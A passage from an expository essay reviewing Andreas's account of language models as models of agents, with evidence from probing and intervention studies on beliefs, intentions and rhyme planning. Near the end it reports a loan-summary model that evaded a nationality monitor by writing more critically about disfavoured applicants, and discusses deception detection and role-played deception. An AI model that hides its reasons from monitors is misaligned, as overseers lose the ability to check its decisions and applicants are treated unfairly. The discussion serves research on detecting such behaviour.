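- **C1:** While predicting the next word, they sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text so far, and of other agents mentioned in it.
- **C2:** These representations then affect what the model predicts, and so have the same relation to its text as an agent's states have to what the agent says.

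A probe can provide evidence for C1, and an intervention for C2. The sample about Pat is suggestive, but it shows only the output, not what produced it.

### The incoherent encyclopedia

Andreas tests both claims in a world simple enough for him to know every author's beliefs. Some propositions, such as "cats are mammals", belong to a set 𝒜 and others to a set ℬ. A-type authors believe everything in 𝒜, B-type authors believe everything in ℬ, and O-type authors believe everything in both, even where the sets contradict each other. The three types are equally common. Each article in the encyclopedia has a single author, who lists propositions drawn at random from those they believe.

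Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each. The articles had markers at the start and end but no information about who wrote them. He then trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network) to predict the articles. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read in a list of numbers called its hidden state, which here had 512 entries.

Andreas then used the trained network to generate new articles. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. These shares are close to those in the training data, where each type wrote a third of the articles. If the two sets are equal in size and don't overlap, a network that ignored earlier propositions would produce ten in a row from 𝒜 only once in 1,024 articles. The slight excess of O-type articles could come from occasional errors, since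 a single proposition from ℬ turns an A-type article into an O-type one. Chance can't be ruled out either, because Andreas doesn't give the number of articles he sampled.

For C1, Andreas trained a linear probe to identify the author's type from the hidden state at the fifth token. The probe was right for 98% of articles it had not seen.

### How good is 98%?

Andreas does not calculate the best achievable accuracy. The calculation below depends on assumptions that he doesn't state: the two sets don't overlap, they are equal in size, each proposition is one token, and an author chooses each proposition independently.

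Suppose the first *n* propositions all come from 𝒜. A B-type author could not have written them. An A-type author always chooses from 𝒜, but an O-type author does so only half the time, so their chance of doing so *n* times in a row is 2⁻ⁿ. Since the two types were equally likely at the start:

*P*(A-type | *n* propositions from 𝒜) = 1 / (1 + 2⁻ⁿ)

The next proposition can come from ℬ only if the author is O-type, and an O-type author draws from ℬ half the time. In the table, the first two probabilities apply when every proposition so far comes from 𝒜, and the last column covers all articles.

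| Propositions read | Probability of an A-type author | Probability that the next is from ℬ | Best accuracy in identifying the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 2/3 (66.7%) |
| 3 | 8/9 | 1/18 | 11/12 (91.7%) |
| 5 | 32/33 | 1/66 | 47/48 (97.9%) |

The best strategy after five propositions is to answer "A-type" if they all come from 𝒜, "B-type" if they all come from ℬ, and "O-type" otherwise. This is always right about A-type and B-type authors. It is wrong about an O-type author only if all five propositions come from one set, which has a probability of 2 × 1/32 = 1/16. The overall accuracy is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 + (1/3 × 15/16) = 47/48.

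On these assumptions, the probe was as accurate as it could be. Its few mistakes are not evidence of a flaw in the network, because some O-type authors look just like A-type or B-type authors after five propositions.

Different assumptions change the limit. If the start marker counts as the first token, the network has read only four propositions by the fifth token, and the limit drops to 23/24, or 95.8%. If "cats are mammals" takes three tokens, the network has not finished reading the second proposition by then, and the limit is no more than 5/6. Overlap between the sets would also lower the limit. If each set has 20 propositions and authors never repeat one, the limit rises to about 98.4%. Andreas's result therefore fits best if each token stands for a whole proposition.

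The probe could be just as accurate if the network recorded only which of the two sets had appeared so far, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the network represents an *author*. A stricter test could use the third column of the table. If the network's state works like a degree of belief about who is writing, the network should give propositions from ℬ a total probability of 1/6 after one proposition from 𝒜 and 1/66 after five. A network that recorded only "all from 𝒜 so far" would give the same probability both times. Andreas does not report these probabilities.

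*Learning Source Structure* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. It trains transformers, the type of network used in most current language models, on sequences from randomly drawn sources and measures them against exact Bayesian prediction. In one family of sources, the rules for what follows each token have a common basis, so what follows one token is evidence about what will follow the others, much as one proposition from 𝒜 changes the probabilities of all the later ones.

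### Changing the hidden state

To test C2, Andreas replaced the network's initial hidden state with the average of its states for A-type articles. As he predicted, the share of A-type text the network generated rose, from 31% to 89%. The remaining 11% was O-type.

The 11% of articles that weren't A-type don't necessarily show a failure. If the averaged state were equivalent to having read three propositions from 𝒜, an ideal predictor would also write A-type articles about 89% of the time (8/9). The match may be a coincidence, since Andreas doesn't say which positions in the articles he averaged over.

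The intervention confirms only that the network's internal state carries information about the author's type and that the output depends on that state. It doesn't isolate a part of the network that represents the author alone, because Andreas replaced all 512 numbers at once. In an LSTM, anything that affects later output has to pass through the internal state, so giving the network the state it has when it is reading an A-type article is much like starting it partway through one.

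The experiment also doesn't test the whole three-step model, because the encyclopedia's authors have beliefs but no desires, and form no intentions about what to tell anyone. Andreas acknowledges that real authors write to achieve goals and don't list facts at random. His experiment therefore supports C1 and C2 for one very simple kind of belief.

It also depends on beliefs occurring together. A proposition from 𝒜 helps to predict the others only because many authors believe the whole set. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) varied this feature in an arithmetic experiment, reported in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Each invented operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, if the true meaning was addition and the false one was subtraction, an agent who used the true meaning would get 5 from 3 and 2, and an agent who used the false one would get 1.

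In one set of training data, two of the four agents used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and the other two did so at most 20% of the time. In the other set, each agent was reliable about different operators. Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on each set. They then trained a probe on half the operators to detect whether the network was about to answer truthfully, and tested it on the other half. The probe worked when the same agents were reliable about every operator, but worked less well when they weren't. Each equation began with the agent's name, so the network didn't have to infer which agent had produced it. But it did have to learn what the reliable agents had in common, which it could do only when the data contained a group of agents who were reliable about every operator.

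### Do real texts fit the model?

In the three-step model, the utterance depends on the author's beliefs and desires only through the intention. The model therefore allows for lies. Suppose Ruth believes the bus will be late but wants her sister to stop worrying. Her beliefs and desires lead her to intend to convey that it will be on time, and she writes "Bus is on time".

But authors also reveal things they don't intend to convey. Someone who writes "swede" instead of "rutabaga" probably learned English in Britain, which helps predict her spelling and perhaps some of her opinions. Andreas could include her vocabulary in *I*, but then *I* would no longer be just the message she means to convey. He could instead let her background affect the utterance directly, which would change step 3. He accepts that the model is a simplification and that other mental states, such as emotions, also affect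 what people write. Joshi and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out intention. In their version, text depends directly on an agent's characteristics, which can include beliefs and style.

Another assumption is that every text has a purpose. Andreas notes that some training text has no particular communicative intention behind it, and that some comes from automated processes that can't be called intentional. Automated text has become much more common since he wrote. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on a random sample of 10,000 English-language web pages from July 2026. It found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them, and in over a third of those published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The program makes mistakes, but it flagged only about 1% of .com pages in samples from 2021,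 so false alarms can't explain most of the increase.

The share is higher for articles alone. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the company Graphite found that about half of new online articles have been mainly AI-generated since early 2025. Axios adds that many articles are no longer purely the work of people or of AI. A person may request an article for a purpose but leave all the wording to a program. The person's intention is then real, but *p*_utterance describes the program's writing patterns rather than the person's.

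A model can predict a text better if it has detected that a chatbot wrote it, so inferring the source of a text still helps with prediction. But some of what the model infers about that source won't be anyone's belief, desire or intention.

The model also gives each text a single author, but encyclopedia articles often have several, forum threads have many, and novels contain characters who disagree with their author. C1 partly allows for this by including agents mentioned in the text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. The paper argues that to continue the story, a language model has to represent what Linda and David each believe and want, and what the story's implied author is trying to do.

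Minder and colleagues added a second voice to 51.4 million training documents, about 10% of the total. They inserted short first-person reflections, written by another model to express a set of values, and put a special marker before each one to signal the change of speaker. Models that received the reflections throughout training followed those values better than models that received them only near the end. A model can therefore learn a voice from documents with more than one author, at least when the text marks where one voice stops and another begins.

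Without such markers, readers may be unable to tell how many authors a text had. Suppose an A-type and a B-type author write an article together and toss a coin to decide who adds each proposition. Under the calculation's assumptions, their articles would look exactly like those of an O-type author. Readers could not tell whether one person held contradictory beliefs or two people disagreed, and a model could predict both kinds of article as well as possible without representing the difference. Andreas lists this kind of ambiguity among the reasons programs often learn the wrong hidden variables from unlabelled data.

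### Telling beliefs from desires

In Andreas's test, beliefs share information with past observations, while desires share information only with actions. The amount shared is called mutual information and is measured in bits.

Suppose the news reports a bus strike on half of all mornings, and Ruth always accepts the report. Her state of mind about the strike has one bit of mutual information with the news, so it counts as a belief. Whether she prefers lectures to lunches doesn't depend on the news, but it affects where she goes, so it counts as a desire.

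Intention does not fit either definition neatly. If Ruth intends to take the bus on mornings without a strike and to cycle on the others, her intention has one bit of mutual information with the news and one bit with how she travels, so it would count as a belief under Andreas's test. He gives no separate test for intention, even though the main point of Bratman's theory is that intention differs from belief and desire.

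The definitions also fit poorly with desires that depend on experience, such as wanting bread after smelling a bakery. They even classify the "beliefs" of the encyclopedia's authors as desires. Andreas defines a desire as independent of observations and strongly related to what an author writes. The "beliefs" meet both conditions because the authors observe nothing, receive their sets of propositions at random, and write from them. The experiment includes no earlier period in which the authors could have learned the propositions. The definitions work better as a rough guide to systems that learn as they act, such as a robot mapping a building, than as a general account of belief and desire.

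### A message and a commitment

Andreas uses "communicative intention" to mean a representation of information to pass on to others that will lead them to act in ways that serve the author's desires. This definition leaves out Grice's condition that the hearer should recognise the intention. It also differs from Bratman's (1987) definition, in which an intention is an element of a partial plan and guides further reasoning.

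Suppose Ruth decides at breakfast to message her sister by eleven that she can't come to lunch. Her commitment to sending the message lasts all morning. It leads her to charge her phone, rules out leaving the phone at home, and makes her try again if the message doesn't go through. In Andreas's equations, by contrast, the intention *I* only produces the utterance.

The equations do match Bratman's theory in one respect. Because step 2 is a random draw, two authors with the same beliefs and desires can form different intentions, just as Ruth can settle on the 11.20 when the 11.22 would suit her equally well. *I* therefore contains information that *B* and *D* do not. Someone who reduces intention to desire could reply that the randomness only hides small differences in what the authors want.

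A single *I* for each text also fits long texts poorly. Grosz and Sidner described conversations as having purposes within purposes, and an essay defending rutabagas would have them too. Its author might intend to convince farmers, decide halfway through to answer an objection, and then notice that the answer has weakened her case. To represent this, the model would need several intentions that depend on one another, and beliefs that change as she writes. The full belief-desire-intention cycle includes such changes, but the three steps go through it only once.

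### A writer with no opinions at the start

A human author has beliefs before writing the first word. Andreas points out that a language model "does not begin with a commitment to any specific set of beliefs," and that information about the supposed author enters gradually, and partly by chance, as it picks each token.

In the encyclopedia, an ideal network would start by assigning a probability of 1/3 to each type of author. If the first proposition it samples comes from 𝒜, the probability of an A-type author rises to 2/3, which makes further propositions from 𝒜 more likely. Four more of them raise that probability to 32/33. The network doesn't sample an author type in advance, but over many articles its output has the same distribution as if it had sampled the author type first and then the propositions.

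Andreas concludes that it makes little sense to ask whether such a network as a whole believes a proposition, because beliefs exist only for the particular authors it is modelling. For example, if the proposition that cats are mammals belongs only to 𝒜, A-type and O-type authors believe it, and the network can imitate both.

The two procedures differ when someone has to make a choice without revealing it. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a game of 20 questions in which a chatbot has to think of an object. A person would pick one and stick to it, but the chatbot doesn't pick one, and any object that fits its answers so far is still possible.

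*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) explains why, using a game in which a model must secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". The instruction and the reply determine the model's state, so the state is the same in every run. If the model is later asked for its number and answers "4" in one run and "7" in another, the difference must have arisen after that reply, when the program picked its tokens. Answering "7" every time would not prove that the model had chosen 7 before replying "DONE" either, because the answer reflects its state after it has processed the later question.

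*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) turns this into a numerical test. The experimenter asks a model to think of a number, then asks in separate trials whether it is 1, whether it is 2, and so on. If the model has one fixed number and answers honestly, the probabilities of "yes" must add up to 1. A model that answers "yes" half the time to each of ten numbers gets a total of 5, which can show that it has no fixed choice. But a total of 1 doesn't show that a model has chosen a number, because a model that answers "yes" a tenth of the time to each would get the same total without choosing one.

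A model can keep to a choice if the choice is in its text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* suggests an internal monologue, hidden from the user, in which the chatbot records the object it has chosen. This record partly functions as an intention in Bratman's sense, because it lasts and limits what can come next. In the encyclopedia, the propositions already on the page serve as such a record of the author's type.

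Even so, this is closer to accumulating evidence than to commitment. After nine propositions from 𝒜, an ideal network still assigns a probability of about 1 in 1,000 to the next one coming from ℬ. If the program happens to pick one from ℬ, the network immediately switches from modeling an A-type author to modeling an O-type author. It has no plan that the new proposition disrupts and no reason to correct it, whereas Ruth would notice if she had got on the wrong bus.

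Modern chatbots start from a narrower range of authors than the encyclopedia network does. Marks and colleagues, who credit Andreas among others for the idea, propose that a model learns to imitate many characters and that training on conversations then refines one of them, "the Assistant". They are unsure how completely this explains chatbots' behaviour. If they are right, a chatbot's first word already comes from a fairly specific speaker with typical beliefs and goals, but that speaker could still answer "DONE" without having chosen a number.

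## What has been found inside language models: intentions, beliefs and goals

The invented encyclopedia's writers have beliefs but no desires or intentions. For evidence from real text, Andreas turns to three earlier studies, published between 2017 and 2022. The study of intentions used product reviews, the study of beliefs, which he co-authored, used text adventures and laboratory instructions, and the study of goals used trick questions. Later work distinguishes more strictly between information that a probe can find in a model and information that the model uses.

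### A unit for praise and complaint

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the text roughly one character at a time. The network was a 4,096-unit variant of the LSTM that Andreas used for the encyclopedia. The training data did not include the star ratings.

They then trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the network's internal state, and noticed that it relied almost entirely on a single unit. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

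Radford and colleagues also held the unit at a high or low value while the network generated text. The high value produced text such as "Best hammock ever!", and the low value produced complaints about broken products and empty packages, though some of these reviews also contained praise. Many samples in both groups were clumsy or ungrammatical.

Andreas takes the unit to represent part of an author's communicative intention, namely the intention to express a favourable or unfavourable attitude. This fits his definition of an intention as a message to convey. A paid reviewer who praises a hammock she hates writes much the same text as a happy customer, so the unit presumably tracks what the author expresses rather than what she believes.

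The tone of the words could explain the result just as well. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of the *local* sentiment of a review. Suppose Ruth writes that her bus was late and the heating was broken, but that she would still recommend the route. The estimate would probably fall and then rise, while her intention to recommend the route stays the same. A classifier that used short sequences of words, without a language model, scored 91.87% on the same film reviews, so high accuracy on this task is possible with only sensitivity to wording.

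The intervention shows that the network uses the unit when it writes. But an intention in Bratman's sense has to persist on its own. The experimenters set the unit again at every step, so they didn't test whether the network would have kept to a positive or negative review by itself.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Researchers can use rhyming verse to look for something more like a plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts two ways a model could write the second line of a couplet, both of which may produce the same words. A model that improvises picks one word after another and looks for a rhyme when it reaches the end, while a model that plans chooses the rhyme first and then picks earlier words that lead up to it.

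Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network, built from 30 million "features", to imitate parts of the model. Only a few features are active at any time, and many respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas or rabbits.

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

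They then changed these features in the original model. Suppressing "rabbit" made the line end with "a powerful habit" and removed the comparison that had led up to the rabbit. Adding a feature for "green" produced lines that ended in "green". As a control, they made the same change at other positions in the text, but it affected the ending only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the added word 70% of the time.

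The "rabbit" feature is much closer to a partial plan than the sentiment unit is. It fixes the last word of the line, leaves the earlier words open and helps to select "like a" as a way to reach "rabbit". But it falls short of an intention in other ways. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, so the model may not have settled on either word. And when the experimenters added the feature for "green" to a poem whose first line ended in "fall", the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green." Someone who had chosen "all" to make a rhyme would notice that ending with "green" prevents it. However, the added feature may have been strong enough to overwhelm any such check.

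Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either their method missed such features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. They also say that their tools gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are ones where the tools worked. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) write in *What's the plan?* that outsiders cannot reproduce the result because the model is proprietary.

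### Looking for plans in open models

Several groups have since looked for similar plans in models that anyone can download. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning more strictly, by two causal effects. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that let the later word fit. Being able to predict later outputs with a probe is not enough, because a probe could easily do this from the current state of a program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which has no need to plan.

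Their simplest test requires a model to plan only one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the word after that should be "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it.

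Hanna and Ameisen found features for words like "accountant" that were active before the model chose "a" or "an". Setting these features to zero made models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five made models better at it. Multiplying randomly selected features did not help. When they changed the "accountant" feature while freezing all the others, the effect was much weaker, so most of its influence must pass through other features, including some that promote articles. This is evidence against the rival explanation that the feature raises the probability of "an" directly, through word association.

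The same models planned much less in couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning by their definition. To test for backward planning, they compared the words leading up to the new rhyme with the words the model had originally written, and found that neither led into the new rhyme better than the other. The models seemed to write most of the second line without planning for a rhyme, detect that the line was about to end, and then take the sound from the first line.

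Maar and colleagues studied 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters and concluded, more positively, that implicit planning is universal in models of this kind, even small ones. They averaged a model's activations over many lines that end in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at a single position. This changed the ending of one line from "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain". To check whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, they removed the last word of the second line, hid the first line, and had the model fill the gap. Every model supplied a word with the right rhyme more often than chance.

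The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. "Sun and" leads naturally to "rain", but a model could choose those two words very late in the line. In one model that Maar and colleagues examined closely, the parts that carried the rhyme usually affected the output only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also sometimes found features that seemed to be used for planning short phrases, such as "in the night". Both sets of results are consistent with small models planning a phrase but not a whole line.

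Another difficulty is that Maar and colleagues usually intervened at the last word of the first line, where changing the activations is a little like changing the word the model has read. If the first line seems to end in "pain", the second should rhyme with "pain", even if the model does not plan the rhyme ahead. An effect at the line break is better evidence of planning, but they found a pronounced one only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, two models from Google.

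*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared probes and interventions at these two positions. Ma and Rui trained a probe on 1,000 couplets to predict the second line's final word from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each of three families, this probe did clearly better than one trained on the activations at the first word of the second line. But on ordinary prose, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The activations at the line break therefore contain information about the coming rhyme.

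They then took two prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results when they replaced the activations at every layer.

| Model | Rhymes changed by copying the last word's activations | Rhymes changed by copying the line break's activations |
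|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the Qwen and Llama models, the rhyme can be decoded at the line break, but changing it there has no effect. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may passively collect information about the preceding word that later steps never use. They also warn that a flexible enough probe can score well by memorising labels, which is one reason to use simple probes and check them against controls.

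In Gemma-3-27B, the information does affect the rhyme. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the components that move information from one position to another. At the last word, neither copying in activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather nor replacing the activations with zeros produced the new rhyme. The main weakness is that the test used only five pairs of prompts. The estimate of 63% for the best single layer has a confidence interval from 48% to 78%.

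Even this result is narrower than the one for Claude. Lindsey and colleagues found particular words represented at the line break in Claude, while the line break in Gemma-3-27B carries the sound that the last word must have, which many words could share. Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma one.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat the Claude experiment on four small open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he added a new rhyme word at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the model began the line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end didn't change. He also replaced the entire state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change.

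Jacopin's controls show how an intervention can mislead. Adding a rhyme feature to these models had an effect at only one position, almost always the last one before the missing word. This resembles the Claude result, where only one position mattered. But random features also had their strongest effects at the last position, though these were far weaker. The position may therefore show only where an intervention has the shortest route to the output. Jacopin thinks his findings limit how far the Claude result extends but don't refute it. He had to search for features that directly promote a word, so he could have missed a plan stored in another form, though copying the entire state should have caught it.

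### Beakers, dogs and Dallas

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), an early study of beliefs, starts from an observation about stories. If a chest contains only a key and someone picks up the key, the chest is empty, even if the text doesn't say so. A model that continues the story sensibly should not have anyone take an apple out of the chest.

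They further trained two language models, BART and T5, on text adventures from a program called TextWorld and on Alchemy, a set of instructions for pouring, draining and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. They then froze each model and trained a linear probe to label statements about the current situation as true, false or unknown. For a statement about the third beaker, the probe read the activations at the words that described that beaker. BART and T5 process the whole passage before they produce these activations, so even the activations for an early description can reflect what happened later.

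The best-known result is that the probe got up to 97% of the entities in the text adventures right. An entity counts as correct only if the probe gets every statement about it right, and a whole situation counts only if every entity in it is correct. The next table compares the 97% figure with other results.

| Source of the answers | Alchemy: entities | Alchemy: whole situations | TextWorld: entities | TextWorld: whole situations |
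|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on trained T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming no change | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| No language model | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

A method with no language model gets 81.8% of the entities in the adventures right, because many facts in these games are easy to guess. In Alchemy, a probe on an untrained network scores 64.9%, so much of the trained model's 75.5% could come from the probe and from regularities in the task. The difference of about 11 points is still real, and the scores for whole situations are harder to explain in these ways. Those scores also show how incomplete the model's representation of the situation is. If the probe got each of seven beakers right 75.5% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all seven right about 14% of the time.

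After the probe, Li and colleagues edited the model's representation of a beaker to mark it as empty or full, and the model's next instructions changed to match. Andreas reports that the model never told anyone to pour out a beaker that the researchers had edited to be empty. He accepts that the explanation might still be purely syntactic. For instance, the edit might weaken the link between that beaker's name and the verb "pour" even if the model doesn't represent the liquid at all. He also cites evidence that models of the time lost track of entities when a text contained negations or distracting details.

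*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) used the same beaker instructions but added explicit descriptions of the current state to the training text. This made models better at both reporting the state and predicting the next instruction. The improvement in prediction implies that the original models either tracked the beakers imperfectly or did not make full use of what they tracked.

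Hanna and Ameisen give a newer example of the gap between having information and using it. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out how many dogs remained, but often failed to use that number to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

Claude 3.5 Haiku gives a clearer case of a model using an unstated fact. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Texas were active along the way. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento", though the prompt mentioned neither state. They also found a parallel shortcut, apparently straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model didn't depend on the intermediate step alone.

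These studies concern facts about the world or a story rather than anyone's beliefs about them. In Andreas's model, *B* represents the beliefs of a particular author or character, which may be false. The text adventures come slightly closer to this, because the probe had to separate false statements from facts the player had not yet discovered. However, the player in these games never believes anything false.

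To separate a character's beliefs from the facts, a researcher needs stories in which the two differ. In one such story, the bus drivers are on strike, but Ruth hasn't heard and is walking to the bus stop. A probe for Ruth's belief should indicate that she expects a bus, while a probe for the facts should indicate that none is coming. An intervention that stops her expecting a bus should lead her to fetch her bicycle, but should not make a bus appear. The story also needs a control, because "hasn't heard" could act as a cue for a stock phrase about disappointment. Ruth could read a poster about the strike as she passes it in one version, and look at her phone as she passes it in another. The wording would be almost the same, but only reading the poster would change her belief.

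Andreas's samples about Pat and the bowling ball resemble such a test, since Pat makes a wrong prediction and the text then corrects it. But the samples show only behaviour, and phrases like "has never seen this demonstration before" often come before a naive mistake.

Lies are also hard to identify in chatbots because a prompt may change what the model treats as true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses tests meant to detect lies by comparing a model's answers in different contexts. Suppose a chatbot normally says that the 11.20 train is running, but says that it isn't after a prompt that describes a strike. An experimenter who takes the first answer as the model's real belief will count the second as a lie. But if the prompt changed the belief, the second answer is honest. The paper reports cases in which this seems to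 happen.

### Professor Smith and the trick questions

Andreas's evidence about desires comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans compiled. They chose questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong, including many about urban legends and popular misunderstandings. With an ordinary prompt, the models they tested usually gave false answers, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. One would expect this of systems that imitate writers in general, since a better imitator reproduces common mistakes more reliably.

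Lin and colleagues then changed the prompt that preceded the questions. A helpful prompt presented the answers as the work of a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully and wanted to tell the truth. A harmful prompt contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Neither prompt gave information about the test questions. Andreas reports that about 38% of answers were truthful with the default prompt, 58% with the helpful one and under 20% with the harmful one.

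The models therefore contained more correct answers than they normally gave, and the prompt affected which answers they gave. But this experiment changed only the input. Without a probe or an intervention on the activations, it can't show that the model represented Professor Smith's desire to be truthful. A prompt in a careful, academic style might make careful, academic answers more probable even if the model doesn't represent what the writer wants. A cautious prompt could also raise the score by making the model decline to answer, if the scoring counts that as truthful.

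The prompts also mix desires with beliefs. People who write about conspiracy theories often believe them and want to inform their readers, so in Andreas's notation, the harmful prompt may change *B* and leave *D* unchanged. The helpful prompt has a similar problem, because readers expect a professor to be honest and also to know more than most people. A cleaner test would keep the writer's knowledge fixed and change only the purpose. For example, Professor Smith could write one set of answers for a textbook and another for a party game in which the most convincing wrong answer wins.

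The questions have been public for several years, so the training data of newer models may include them or explanations of the correct answers. This makes high scores by those models harder to interpret.

### From a direction to a goal

More recent work looks for traits and tendencies inside the model. A common method, which Maar and colleagues used for rhymes, is to compare average activations in two kinds of text and treat the difference as a direction along which to push the model. They took the method from a 2024 paper by Andy Arditi and others, which reported that a single direction mediates whether a chatbot refuses a request. The earlier sentiment unit resembles these directions, but it is a single unit, and Radford and colleagues did not find it by comparing averages.

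A direction that makes a model refuse shows that the model has a switch for refusing, but not what the refusal is for. Smith and colleagues note that models differ widely in whether they reason about a request or react to superficial features of it. They make a similar point about deception with the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe that it needs to relieve itself, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see what it does when the owner is obviously sceptical.

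Smith and colleagues apply this to a language model that another group had trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and decided on the loan. The training rewarded decisions that favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. This could be a plan to conceal the real reason for a decision, or it could be a habit of writing more critically about some nationalities, with no representation of the monitor. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but say only further investigation could settle it.

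Varying the situation, as with the sceptical owner, resembles Bratman's way of testing what the two bombers intend. If the model wants to deceive the monitor, it should write differently when the monitor is removed, or when it is told that the monitor now checks for critical language. Neither change should make much difference if the model only has a habit. A probe trained on the original summaries could succeed whether the model wants to deceive or only has a habit, because the probe would only have to detect that the model is about to criticise an applicant.

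Asking the model is not a reliable alternative. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Inside the model, one set of features had estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. The model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, which is not how it learned to add. Its account of its own goals could be wrong for the same reason.

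### Many authors or one assistant

Andreas's assumption that a language model simulates many authors still fits the first stage of training. It fits a finished chatbot less well, because the chatbot usually speaks as one character, which Smith and colleagues describe as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

A model trained as an assistant can still play other characters. Researchers have found it difficult to make the assistant deceive anyone, so they often have the model play a deceptive character in a fictional scenario, which it does readily. Smith and colleagues doubt that this counts as deception by the model, which may only be following an instruction to play a role. In Andreas's terms, the model may be representing two agents, a character who wants to mislead someone and an assistant who wants to write the scene the user asked for. A probe for the desire to mislead might detect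 the character's desire even though the assistant doesn't share it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a default persona could change a model's response to a prompt like the harmful one in TruthfulQA. Suppose the prompt is 50 times as likely to come from a conspiracy theorist as from a careful writer. If the model considers the two equally likely before seeing the prompt, it should then give the conspiracy theorist a probability of 50/51, or about 98%. If training has made the careful writer the default persona, 999 times as likely as the conspiracy theorist before the prompt, the same prompt raises the conspiracy theorist's probability to only 50/1,049, or about 5%. In both cases the model infers who is speaking, but in the second it starts with a strong expectation. Real training may not work this neatly.

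The loan model fits this account less well. It learned to write biased summaries because they earned a reward, not because it was predicting what a human author would write. When training rewards outcomes, a model's output no longer has to approximate the distribution *p*(*U*) of human texts. Any desire one might attribute to such a model has a different origin from Professor Smith's wish to be truthful. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such training may also encourage more planning, since a model that trains on its own text has to continue from its mistakes, such as writing "a" before "accountant". In ordinary prediction training, the text supplies the correct "an" whatever the model would have chosen.

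Some of the internal mechanisms seem to come from pretraining, before models are trained to follow instructions. Maar and colleagues tested nearly all their models before and after instruction training. The later versions rhymed more consistently and scored higher on most measures of planning. But in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, a change at the line break could redirect the rhyme in both versions, so these models had already learned to use that position during pretraining.

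## Systems that speak from an explicit plan: Cicero and later hybrid agents

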